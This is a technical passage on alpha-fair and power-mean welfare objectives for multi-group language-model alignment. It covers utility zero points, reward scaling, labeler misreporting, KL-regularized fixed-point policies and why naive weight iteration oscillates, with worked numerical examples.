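Always answering A gives one group a utility of 1 and the other 0.1, but the favored group alternates between prompts, so each group averages 0.55. Mixing A and B balances the groups' average utilities within each prompt, although each individual answer still favors one group. Only answering C balances the groups' utilities in every answer.

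Of these measures, only whole-policy welfare gives each group a single weight across all prompts. Per-prompt welfare gives each group a separate weight at each prompt that depends on the group's expected reward there. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) also uses weights that vary by prompt, but fixes them before scoring any response. A stakeholder gets more weight the more it would lose by receiving a shared answer instead of one written for it alone.

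Per-response welfare does not need changing weights, because the power mean of a response's rewards is a fixed number. It can therefore serve as an ordinary reward, and the exponential formula for the KL-regularized optimum applies to it directly. Bakker and colleagues ranked their candidate statements by per-response welfare. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) also transforms each reward before adding them up, partly so that training puts less emphasis on rewards that are already high. Papers do not always distinguish between the measures. Xiong and Singh, for example, introduce their objective as a power mean of each response's rewards, but their algorithm targets a power mean of expected rewards, each reduced by the KL penalty.

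An average can hide unfairness that occurs every time, which is the case for judging each outcome separately. *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one choice yields 5 for each of two objectives. A coin toss between two other choices yields 11 for one objective and 0 for the other, which averages 5.5 each. Applying Nash welfare to each play favours the first choice, although the coin toss gives both objectives a higher expected return. Similarly, in the table, always answering C gives each group 0.5, while always answering A gives each 0.55. Chouaki and colleagues accept that Nash welfare can select dominated options when applied this way.

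The better measure depends on whether a good answer can make up for a bad one. A good answer can't do this if a panel will adopt only one statement, as in Bakker and colleagues' experiment. For an assistant that answers many questions from the same people, the average better reflects their experience, unless the same members of a group keep getting the bad answers.

Tasks with many steps add a computational difficulty. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) prove in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing the expected Nash welfare of an episode is APX-hard. That is, for some constant factor, even finding a policy within that factor of the best is NP-hard. Their proof builds a task in which the agent hands out indivisible items one at a time, so a near-optimal policy would solve a division problem already known to be hard. Maximizing the Nash welfare of expected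 rewards is tractable by comparison, because a randomized policy can split each item in expectation, so the problem becomes one of dividing divisible goods.

The best action in such a task also depends on what has already happened. In an example from *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two parties have so far received 10 and 2, so a fair agent gives the next unit to the second. An agent that sees only the current state doesn't have these totals. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) adds the accrued rewards to the state and rewards each action by the increase in welfare it brings. These increases add up to the welfare of the episode, so standard algorithms apply, but the enlarged state space can be very large and the hardness result still holds. When a reward model scores complete responses, the trainer can compute the power mean for each sample without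 tracking accrued rewards.

Whether we average over outcomes before or after computing welfare also changes how α affects the difficulty of the problem. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) compares an agent that divides a fixed budget among $n$ people whose values appear one at a time with a planner who sees all the values in advance. If the agent knows the distributions of the values, it can guarantee half the planner's welfare of expected utilities for every α. For expected welfare, the guarantee is at least 0.19 of the planner's when α is between 0 and 1, but only $1/n$ for every α above 1.

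### Where to put zero

Comparisons show only differences in reward, so they leave a constant undetermined for each group, and this constant can vary by prompt. Zhong and colleagues note that the choice of constant can change which policy maximizes welfare.

Adding the same constant to every group's utility can change the weights a lot. If two groups have equal population weights and utilities of 0.8 and 0.4, then with α = 2 the worse-off group has 4 times the weight of the other. Adding 1 to both utilities reduces that ratio to $(1.8/1.4)^2 \approx 1.65$, and adding 10 instead reduces it to 1.08. For any finite α, a large enough constant brings the objective close to the utilitarian rule.

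The table applies several choices of zero to the running example, where $p$ is the probability of answering A.

| Rewards | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | Best $p$, α = 2 | Best $p$, α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | $0.2+0.8p$ | $0.6-0.3p$ | 0.605 | 0.364 |
| All lowered by 0.2 | $0.8p$ | $0.4-0.3p$ | 0.506 | 0.364 |
| All raised by 1 | $1.2+0.8p$ | $1.6-0.3p$ | 1 | 0.364 |
| Anchored at 0.5 | $0.1+0.8p$ | $0.65-0.3p$ | 0.745 | 0.5 |

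Raising every reward by 1 makes the α = 2 policy identical to the utilitarian one. To get back to $p = 0.605$, the developer would have to raise α to about 5.7. A value of α therefore means little unless the developer also states where utility is zero. Adding the same constant to every group's utility doesn't change the maximin policy, but adding different constants does, as in the last row.

**A positive offset** is the simplest way to keep utilities positive. Zhong and colleagues assume a bound on the size of the rewards and add a constant larger than the bound. But a cautious bound requires a large constant, which weakens the effect of α. The developer is then setting inequality aversion through both α and the constant, even though the constant looks like a technical detail.

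**Anchoring** fixes the expected reward of a known policy instead. Xiong and Singh require every objective to have the same expected reward $C$ under a base policy. If the base is the reference policy, a group's utility is $C$ plus its gain or loss in expected reward relative to that policy. The undetermined constants cancel, so comparison data are enough to compute this utility. The last row of the table uses a reference policy that picks A and B equally often, with $C = 0.5$.

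A positive $C$ keeps every group's utility above zero at the reference policy, where training starts. Its size sets how much a group can lose before its utility reaches zero. With $C = 0$, utility is just the gain over the reference policy, so every utility starts at zero and the weights are infinite. In the running example no policy gives both groups a gain, so the objective with $C = 0$ isn't defined anywhere. At α = 1, setting $C = 0$ gives John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, in which each party compares a deal with what it gets if talks fail. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a designer must specify this fallback, and usually leaves it implicit.

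Anchoring also erases any inequality in the starting model. The uniform reference policy gives groups 1 and 2 rewards of 0.6 and 0.45, so at α = 2 the original rewards would give group 2 a weight 1.78 times group 1's. After anchoring, the weights start out equal. Where rewards have a natural zero, such as the share of tasks a model completes, keeping that zero is better.

**Clipping** replaces negative rewards with zero, and it is the hardest of these methods to defend. Suppose one policy gives a group rewards of −2 and 1 equally often, and another always gives 0.2. The second policy has the higher true average (0.2 versus −0.5), but after clipping the first does (0.5 versus 0.2). Clipping also removes any incentive to replace a terrible answer with a bad one, since both count as zero. The zero point remains arbitrary, because the undetermined constant decides which rewards are negative.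 If the developer clips the group's average instead, the order of policies can no longer reverse, but the group's weight is infinite when that average is zero.

### The scale of one group's rewards

Suppose we multiply one group's rewards by $k$ and leave the others alone. Its utility and the gradient of its utility both grow by a factor of $k$, so its term in the welfare gradient becomes

$$w_g (kU_g)^{-\alpha}\, k\nabla U_g = k^{1-\alpha}\, w_g U_g^{-\alpha}\,\nabla U_g .$$

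The change has the same effect as multiplying the group's population weight by $k^{1-\alpha}$. Doubling a group's rewards doubles its influence at α = 0, leaves it the same at α = 1, halves it at α = 2 and divides it by 16 at α = 5. Fan and colleagues count the lack of any effect at α = 1 as a practical advantage of Nash welfare, because developers don't have to tune the groups' relative scales. Above α = 1, groups with smaller scales gain influence. In the running example at α = 2, doubling group 2's rewards raises the best $p$ from 0.605 to 0.794, which is worse for group 2. Multiplying every group's rewards by the same factor keeps their relative weights the same and changes only the balance with the KL penalty.

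The rule holds only if multiplying a group's rewards multiplies its utility by the same factor, and anchoring utility at a positive $C$ breaks this condition. Every group then has utility $C$ at the starting policy, whatever the scale of its rewards, so doubling a group's rewards doubles its pull on the policy at that point for any α. A developer who chooses α = 1 so that reward scale won't matter loses that benefit by anchoring this way.

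Reward models often score on different scales. *DARC* (2026), which combines several reward models, standardizes each model's scores within a prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Standardized scores average zero, so an alpha-fair objective would still need an offset to make them positive. Standardizing also gives a group's scores the same spread on every prompt, regardless of how much the group cares about it.

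Another approach measures each group's welfare relative to the best it could get. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares a group's welfare with that of its own best feasible policy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to the bargaining problem gives every party the same share of its largest possible gain. If we rescale the running example so that each group's worst policy is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, the utilities become $p$ and $1-p$. The best policy is then $p = 0.5$ for every positive α. The choice of α no longer matters because the rescaled utilities don't reflect that group 1 has more at stake.

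### Miscalibrated and misreported utilities

Because $U_g$ is only the output of a reward model, a high weight may reflect a badly calibrated model and not a badly served group. *InfAlign* (2024) compares the scores of a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data with the ranks of the same responses. The scores did not match the ranks on most of the ten prompts tested, and the size of the mismatch varied with the prompt. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate what labelers value from how much attention they pay or which answers they pick by habit. A group whose labelers read quickly can therefore appear to have weak preferences. A larger α magnifies the effect of such errors on the weights. If the model understates a group's utility by 10 per cent, the group's weight is 11 per cent too high at α = 1 and 69 per cent too high at α =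 5.

The utilitarian sum (α = 0) also needs comparable rewards, because a group's influence on it is proportional to the scale of that group's rewards. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines utilities as comparable when some common unit could express them all, and shows that utilities can fail this test even when they are all measured in money. The utilitarian choice of policy doesn't depend on where each group's zero is set, but the alpha-fair choice does when α > 0.

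Data on how strongly people agree with each statement would help more. Bakker and colleagues assume for simplicity that people's preferences are comparable. Their participants rated agreement on a seven-point scale, but they trained the reward model only on which of two statements a person rated higher. This discards the levels of agreement, which are needed to compute a power mean. A developer could train on the ratings themselves, although people may use the scale differently.

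Another problem with ratings is that a group can gain by understating its rewards. In the running example at α = 2, if group 2 understates all its rewards by 0.1, the best $p$ falls from 0.605 to 0.478 and group 2's true utility rises from 0.419 to 0.457. With comparisons, a group can't report a lower overall level, but labelers can still exaggerate their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that labelers can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under both MaxMin-RLHF and Zhong and colleagues' utilitarian method, so neither method is strategyproof. With the utilitarian method, one dishonest labeler can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the labeler overstates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

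However, the same paper proves that, with $k$ labelers, every strategyproof method has cases in which it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses a classic theorem of voting theory, under which such a method must either follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule. In the running example, this rule would pick a group at random and give its favourite answer, giving utilities of 0.6 and 0.45. Neither group could gain by lying, but the average would be 0.525, compared with a best possible 0.65.

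As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each labeler's reward parameters separately and take the median, with an allowance for uncertainty, so that one person's exaggeration has little effect. The remaining gain from lying shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons per labeler. This result requires broad data from every labeler and policies that can vary each feature independently. The method is also designed for average welfare. A developer could take the median within each group and then apply alpha-fair weights, but this would not stop a whole group from exaggerating together.

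### Measuring progress instead of level

Progress has a natural zero, because a group that gains nothing from a training step has made none. Ban and Ji (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, apply alpha-fairness to progress in a method called FairGrad. Their setting is a single neural network that learns several tasks, each with its own loss, a measure of error that training reduces. If $g_i$ is the gradient of task $i$'s loss and the parameters move a small distance along $-d$, the loss falls at the rate $g_i^\top d$. FairGrad treats this rate as the task's utility and, at every step, looks for the direction of limited length that maximizes

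$$\sum_i \frac{(g_i^\top d)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}, \qquad g_i^\top d \ge 0 .$$

At the optimum, $d$ points along the gradient of this sum, $\sum_i (g_i^\top d)^{-\alpha} g_i$. With a suitable choice of length we can write $d = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$, where $\lambda_i = (g_i^\top d)^{-\alpha}$. Collecting the task gradients as the columns of a matrix $G$, so that $d = G\lambda$, gives

$$G^\top G\,\lambda = \lambda^{-1/\alpha},$$

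with the power applied to each entry. Ban and Ji write $w$ for these weights, but they are endogenous weights and not population weights. FairGrad solves the equation numerically at each step and then updates the network along $-d$.

If the gradients are at right angles, the equation separates and each task's progress is $\|g_i\|^{2/(1+\alpha)}$. When one gradient is twice as long as the other, its task progresses 4 times as fast at α = 0, twice as fast at α = 1 and 1.6 times as fast at α = 2. The weights depend on how steep the losses currently are, so a task with a very high loss gets little weight if its loss is easy to reduce. Measuring progress removes the zero-point problem but not the scale problem, since multiplying one loss by $k$ still multiplies that task's pull by $k^{1-\alpha}$.

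In 2024 FairGrad compared well with other methods for balancing tasks. Ban and Ji report the average drop in performance relative to training a separate network for each task. On 40 facial-attribute recognition tasks, the drop was 0.37 per cent for FairGrad and 4.15 per cent for an equally weighted sum of losses. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with two tasks, the drops were 5.18 and 22.60 per cent respectively. On ten robot tasks, FairGrad succeeded 84 per cent of the time, matching the best competing methods whose results others had reproduced. In a separate comparison of α = 1, 2, 5 and 10, α = 2 did best on both datasets tested, and the drop on Cityscapes rose from 3.90 per cent at α = 2 to 10.54 per cent at α = 10. Ban and Ji searched for the α that gave the best results in their own experiments. They advise others to choose α by how much priority struggling tasks should get, and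 say that slight fine-tuning afterwards can improve overall accuracy.

The same paper also transforms the level of each loss, replacing $l_i$ with $l_i^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$, which divides the task's gradient by $l_i^{\alpha}$. Because training minimizes losses, a positive α gives less weight to the tasks with the highest losses, the reverse of its effect on utilities. The experiments use α = 0.5, so a task with four times the loss gets half the weight. When applied to the plain sum of losses, the transformation cut the drop on Cityscapes from 22.60 to 10.86 per cent. This result is evidence for correcting differences in scale, but it is little evidence about helping the tasks that do worst.

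Ban and Ji prove that some subsequence of FairGrad's steps converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small step improves every task at once. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, give conditions for a convergence rate. With smooth losses and a suitable step size, the distance from stationarity falls as one over the square root of the number of steps if every update is a weighted average of the task gradients and makes no task worse to first order. FairGrad's direction meets both conditions on the updates after rescaling.

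A Pareto stationary point can still be a poor compromise. In the running example, every change in $p$ helps one group and hurts the other, so every policy is Pareto stationary. If a model starts at $p = 0.5$, with utilities of 0.6 and 0.45, FairGrad would leave it there for any α. The alpha-fair objective on utility levels moves $p$ to 0.605 at α = 2 and to 0.364 in the maximin limit.

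## The KL-regularized optimal policy as a fixed point

Once the utilities are defined, the next task is to find the policy that maximizes welfare minus the KL penalty. For a single reward, the exponential formula gives that policy directly. With several groups and a positive α, the formula still holds if the blended reward $\sum_g \lambda_g r_g$ replaces the single reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_g \lambda_g(\pi^*)\,r_g(x,y)\Big).$$

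But the weights depend on the utilities that $\pi^*$ gives the groups, so the policy appears on both sides of the equation. A policy that satisfies the equation is a fixed point, meaning that if a developer computes the weights from the group utilities under that policy and then solves the frozen-weight problem, the solution is the same policy.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the single-reward formula to statistical physics and control theory, and observes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. In *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Chizat (2022) uses the version with the policy on both sides to study noisy training of very wide neural networks. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply it to image generators.

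### Deriving the formula

Suppose the objective is $S_\alpha(U(\pi)) - \beta D(\pi)$, where $D(\pi)$ is the KL divergence from the reference policy, averaged over prompts. Pick one prompt $x$ and two responses to it, $y$ and $z$, and move a small amount of probability from $z$ to $y$. The formula then follows in three steps.

First, find the effect on welfare. Each group's utility changes in proportion to $r_g(x,y)-r_g(x,z)$, and welfare counts each of these changes with weight $\lambda_g$.

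Second, find the effect on the penalty. The derivative of $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+1$, and the ones cancel because $y$ gains exactly what $z$ loses. Let $\ell(y)$ stand for $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at response $y$. For each unit of probability moved, the objective then changes at a rate proportional to

$$\sum_g\lambda_g\big[r_g(x,y)-r_g(x,z)\big]-\beta\big[\ell(y)-\ell(z)\big].$$

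Third, this rate must be zero at the optimum, because otherwise moving some probability to or from $y$ would raise the objective. So the quantity $\sum_g\lambda_g r_g(x,y)-\beta\,\ell(y)$ must be the same for every response to a given prompt. Solving for $\pi$ and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to one gives the formula.

The third step assumes that the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. Otherwise the developer could not move probability in both directions. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) show why this holds in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. If a policy gives such a response probability zero, raising that probability to a tiny ε reduces the penalty by about $\beta\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while any loss of welfare is only proportional to ε. For small enough ε, the reduction in the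 penalty is larger than the loss of welfare, so the original policy cannot be optimal.

The formula describes the best policy among all probability distributions over responses, but a neural network may not be able to represent it. *TriAlign* therefore first derives the optimal policy without regard to the network, then trains the network to be as close to that policy as possible in KL divergence.

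### Why there is only one fixed point

If the model can give only finitely many responses and all rewards are positive, the objective is continuous on a closed and bounded set of policies, so a best policy exists. By the derivation above, this policy is a fixed point, and it is the only one because the objective is concave.

The proof combines the tangent inequality with an identity for fixed rewards, which *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) states in a general form. With the weights frozen at the values $\lambda^*_g$ that a fixed point $\pi^*$ implies, every policy π satisfies

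$$\sum_g \lambda^*_g U_g(\pi)-\beta D(\pi)=C-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on π. Because welfare is concave, its gain in moving from $\pi^*$ to π is at most the gain in the weighted sum. Writing $J$ for welfare minus the penalty, we get

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Every other policy therefore scores strictly lower than $\pi^*$. Two different fixed points would each have to score strictly higher than the other, so there can be only one, and it is the optimum.

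A negative α would make the welfare function convex, and this argument would fail. Suppose response A is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, and response B is worth 0 to group 1 and 1 to group 2. With α = −1, β = 0.25 and a uniform reference policy, the equation has three solutions, in which the probability of A is 0.021, 0.5 and 0.979. The middle solution is the worst of all policies.

Chizat's version of the inequality also bounds a policy's shortfall from above. Let $\hat\pi$ be the exponential policy for the weights that π implies, which *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) calls the proximal Gibbs distribution. Then

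$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\;\le\; J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The upper bound doesn't require knowing the optimum, so a developer can use it to decide when to stop training.

### One unknown number per group

A policy assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt, but the formula leaves only the weights unknown. Each list of weights λ gives one exponential policy $\pi_\lambda$, and that policy gives each group a utility. The task is then to find weights that satisfy

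$$\lambda_g = w_g\,U_g(\pi_\lambda)^{-\alpha}\qquad\text{for every group } g.$$

With two groups this is two equations in two unknowns, however many prompts there are, because the same weights apply to all of them.

At α = 1 with unit population weights, the solution also minimizes a convex function of the weights:

$$\min_{\lambda>0}\;\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{\sum_g\lambda_g r_g(x,y)/\beta}\Big]-\sum_g\big(1+\log\lambda_g\big).$$

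The derivative of the first term with respect to $\lambda_g$ is $U_g(\pi_\lambda)$, and the derivative of the second is $-1/\lambda_g$, so the minimum is where $\lambda_g = 1/U_g(\pi_\lambda)$. In *Fenchel Tilting*, Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov (2026) derive this kind of problem for any utility that depends on the policy through a fixed list of averages, and give conditions under which its minimum equals the best achievable objective. The expectation uses only the reference policy, so they can solve for the weights on stored samples before they train the generator.

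The maximin rule allows a similar reduction. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) finds the optimal policy for any fixed weights. This leaves a minimization over the weights alone, which the method solves at each step of generating a response.

The reduction works because welfare depends on only a few numbers. Matrenok and colleagues study two training objectives that reward a model for the best of $k$ attempts at a task. When each attempt either succeeds or fails, the objective is a concave function of the success probability, so the only unknown for each task is the success probability under the optimal policy, $p^*$. The solution is an ordinary exponential policy with β replaced by

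$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k(1-p^*)^{k-1}}.$$

The factor $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$ acts like a weight that depends on the optimal policy itself, and it is larger for tasks the model usually fails. With $k=4$ and β = 0.5, training raises a success rate of 0.10 to 0.40 but raises a rate of 0.80 only to 0.81. When attempts earn graded scores, the best score depends on the whole distribution of rewards under the optimal policy, so one number per task is no longer enough.

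### The running example solved

In the running example, response A is worth 1 to group 1 and 0.3 to group 2, and B is worth 0.2 and 0.6. Take the alpha-fair sum with population weights of one, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1. Since $p$ is the probability of A, the fixed-point equation becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.8\,\lambda_1-0.3\,\lambda_2}{0.1},\qquad \lambda_1=(0.2+0.8p)^{-\alpha},\quad \lambda_2=(0.6-0.3p)^{-\alpha}.$$

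The left side rises with $p$. For positive α, the right side falls because a higher $p$ lowers group 1's weight and raises group 2's, so the two sides are equal at exactly one value of $p$.

| α | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Blended reward of A | Blended reward of B | $p$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.300 | 0.800 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.302 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.76 | 2.028 | 1.895 | 0.791 | 0.833 | 0.363 |
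| 2 | 2.17 | 5.66 | 3.868 | 3.828 | 0.598 | 0.679 | 0.420 |

We can check the row for α = 1 from the blended rewards, which differ by 0.133. Dividing by β gives 1.33, so the odds of A are $e^{1.33}\approx 3.78$ and $p = 0.791$. The utilities are then 0.833 and 0.363, and their reciprocals are the weights we started with.

Without the penalty, the best values of $p$ are 1, 0.875 and 0.605, so the penalty moves each towards the reference value of 0.5. At α = 1 and α = 2, it also breaks the tie between the two responses by lowering the ratio of group 2's weight to group 1's from 8/3 to 2.30 and 2.61, respectively. A is then worth slightly more than B, just enough to balance the pull towards the reference policy.

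Computing the weights only once, from the starting policy, can give a poor result. The uniform policy gives utilities of 0.6 and 0.45. At α = 2, the resulting weights lead to $p = 0.9994$, and the objective falls from −3.89 to −4.40, although its best value is −3.85. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* makes a single adjustment of this kind, reweighting a trained agent's actions by scores learned from the agent's original behaviour. The paper justifies this step with a bound that holds only locally, so the argument is strongest when the adjusted policy stays close to the original. In the example, a larger β would keep the two policies close. Repeating the adjustment can overshoot in the other direction, so an iterative solver needs smaller steps.

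Small errors in the weights reduce the frozen-weight objective only slightly. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) prove in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that if the weights sum to one and each is within 5 per cent of its correct value, the resulting policy achieves at least 90 per cent of the best objective, less a tenth of the largest possible penalty. The policy can change much more. At α = 1 in the example, raising group 1's weight by 5 per cent and holding group 2's fixed moves $p$ from 0.791 to 0.860, because the formula divides the error by β. The frozen-weight objective falls by less than 0.1 per cent.

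### Where to put the KL penalty

The penalty can go in three places: outside the alpha-fair sum, outside the power mean, or inside each group's utility. The three objectives are

$$S_\alpha(U)-\beta D,\qquad M_\alpha(U)-\beta D,\qquad S_\alpha(U-\beta D).$$

In the third form, $U - \beta D$ subtracts the same amount, $\beta D$, from every group's utility. Xiong and Singh use this form with a power mean in place of $S_\alpha$. The optimal policy is the same, because no penalty remains outside the welfare function and both functions rank the reduced utilities in the same order.

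The first two objectives lead to the fixed-point equation as written, each with its own weights. For the third, the weights are $\lambda_g = w_g(U_g-\beta D)^{-\alpha}$, and the gradient is

$$\sum_g\lambda_g\big(\nabla U_g-\beta\nabla D\big)=\sum_g\lambda_g\nabla U_g-\beta\Big(\sum_g\lambda_g\Big)\nabla D.$$

Here the weights multiply the penalty as well as the rewards. Setting the gradient to zero along every allowed change in the policy gives

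$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_g q_g\,r_g(x,y)\Big),\qquad q_g=\frac{\lambda_g}{\sum_h\lambda_h}.$$

This policy depends only on the normalized weights $q_g$, which sum to one, so doubling every $\lambda_g$ leaves it unchanged. When the penalty is outside the welfare function, doubling every $\lambda_g$ has the same effect on the exponential formula as halving β.

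The table gives the best $p$ in the running example for β = 0.1.

| Position of the penalty | Population weights | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the sum | 1 and 1 | 0.993 | 0.791 | 0.598 |
| Outside the power mean | ½ and ½ | 0.924 | 0.692 | 0.572 |
| Inside each utility | ½ and ½ | 0.924 | 0.685 | 0.571 |

At α = 0, the first row differs from the others only because its population weights are twice as large. Halving them would give 0.924 there too. At α = 1, halving them would lower 0.791 to 0.743, still above the other two rows. The remaining difference arises because the utilities are below one, which makes the sum's weights large.

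The second and third rows are close because the power mean's weights nearly sum to one, with a total of 1.05 at α = 1. The total cannot be less than one because the tangent to the power mean lies on or above the function, including at the point where every utility equals one.

Putting the penalty inside the welfare function requires each group's utility to exceed $\beta D$, since the function isn't defined otherwise. This causes no trouble in the example with β = 0.1, where the penalty is at most 0.07. With β = 1, the penalty for always answering A would be 0.69, which is more than group 2's utility of 0.3. Subtracting the same penalty from both groups' utilities also raises the ratio between them, which slightly increases the worse-off group's share of the weight.

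### Combining the groups' own optimal policies

Suppose a developer has already trained a separate policy for each group, with the same reference policy and the same β. The exact optimum for group $g$ alone is $\pi_g^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_g/\beta}$. With the penalty inside each utility, the optimal shared policy is a weighted geometric mean of these policies:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_g \pi_g^*(y\mid x)^{\,q_g}.$$

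This follows from substituting the formula for $\pi_g^*$. The exponents on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ sum to one because the $q_g$ do, and the exponents in the exponential factors sum to $\sum_g q_g r_g/\beta$.

In the running example, group 1's own policy has odds of about 2,981 to 1 for A, and group 2's has odds of 0.050 to 1. At α = 1 the normalized weights are 0.343 and 0.657. Raising each group's odds to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives odds of 2.17 to 1, or $p = 0.685$, as in the table.

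*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) uses the geometric mean with fixed weights to combine separately trained models as they generate text. Xiong and Singh point out that the formula fails when the reward is itself a power mean of each response's rewards, because the exponent is then no longer a linear combination. But it still holds for welfare of expected utilities, because the problem is linear when the weights are held fixed. Xiong and Singh can therefore solve the nonlinear problem as a series of linear ones, changing only the weights between rounds and not retraining the groups' policies.

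With the penalty outside the welfare function, the weights usually don't sum to one, so a geometric mean of the groups' policies gives the wrong policy. *PoEM* (2026) handles arbitrary linear combinations by using the log-ratios $\log\pi_g^*-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, each of which equals $r_g/\beta$ up to a constant for the prompt. Adding the weighted sum of these log-ratios to $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and normalizing gives the optimal policy. In the example, the weights for the alpha-fair sum at α = 1 total 3.96, so any training error in a group's policy affects the result more than it would in a geometric mean.

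Generating text from the combined policy is harder than writing down its formula, because language models produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiplying the models' next-token probabilities generally doesn't give the product of their full-response probabilities. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) gives a two-token example with two equally weighted policies. Both policies choose the second of two opening tokens with probability 5/8, but they assign very different probabilities to the token that follows it. The token-by-token method also chooses that opening token with probability 5/8, but the correct probability is 1/2.

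Their correction generates several complete responses and accepts or rejects each new one according to how much the models' predictions differed over the course of the response. In test problems small enough to calculate exactly, one correction step removed about 70 to 95 per cent of the average error. Long responses are much harder to correct. If the two-token example repeats many times within a response, the number of candidates needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the response's length.

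### What happens when the units change

A reward model's units are arbitrary, so a developer might multiply every reward by ten and multiply β by ten to match. This leaves the policy unchanged for a single reward, but with the alpha-fair sum it changes the policy whenever α is positive and the optimum differs from the reference policy.

Let the common factor be $k$. Every utility is then $k$ times as large, so the sum's weights shrink by a factor of $k^{\alpha}$, and the exponent in the formula becomes

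$$\frac{1}{k\beta}\sum_g w_g(kU_g)^{-\alpha}\,k\,r_g=\frac{1}{k^{\alpha}\beta}\sum_g w_gU_g^{-\alpha}\,r_g .$$

This is equivalent to keeping the old units and multiplying β by $k^\alpha$. For $k = 10$, the effective penalty is ten times as strong at α = 1 and a hundred times as strong at α = 2. The power mean's weights don't change, so the two factors of $k$ cancel. They also cancel when the penalty is inside each utility.

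| Position of the penalty | α = 1, original units | α = 1, rewards and β × 10 | α = 2, original units | α = 2, rewards and β × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the sum | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Outside the power mean | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Inside each utility | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

At α = 1, multiplying the rewards by ten adds only a constant to the sum of logarithms, so β needs no adjustment. In general, if the rewards are multiplied by $k$, keeping the policy unchanged requires multiplying β by $k^{1-\alpha}$. At α = 2, for example, multiplying the rewards by ten requires dividing β by ten.

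So we can't reuse a value of β from the alpha-fair sum with another reward model, or compare it across values of α, unless we know the size of the utilities. In the example the utilities are below one, so the sum's weights grow with α and the KL penalty matters less. If the rewards were ten times as large, every utility would exceed one, the weights would shrink as α rose, and the policy would move back towards the reference policy.

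## Solving for the weights and the policy together

One way to try to solve the fixed-point equation is to start from any policy, compute each group's weight from its current utility, solve the frozen-weight problem with the exponential formula, and repeat with the new policy. If the policy stops changing, it is the optimum, but it may keep changing forever, as it does in the running example.

### Why the obvious procedure oscillates

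Take the alpha-fair sum with population weights of one, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, as before. One round of the procedure turns the current probability of A, $p$, into

$$F(p)=\sigma\big(8\,U_1^{-\alpha}-3\,U_2^{-\alpha}\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $U_1=0.2+0.8p$ and $U_2=0.6-0.3p$. The 8 and the 3 are the reward differences, 0.8 and 0.3, divided by β.

At α = 1, the uniform policy gives the two groups utilities of 0.6 and 0.45, so their weights are 1.67 and 2.22 and the next $p$ is 0.999. Group 2's utility then falls to 0.30 and its weight rises to 3.33, so the next $p$ is 0.121. The procedure settles into a cycle between $p$ = 1.000 and $p$ = 0.119, although the solution is $p$ = 0.791. At α = 2, it alternates between almost always answering A and almost always answering B.

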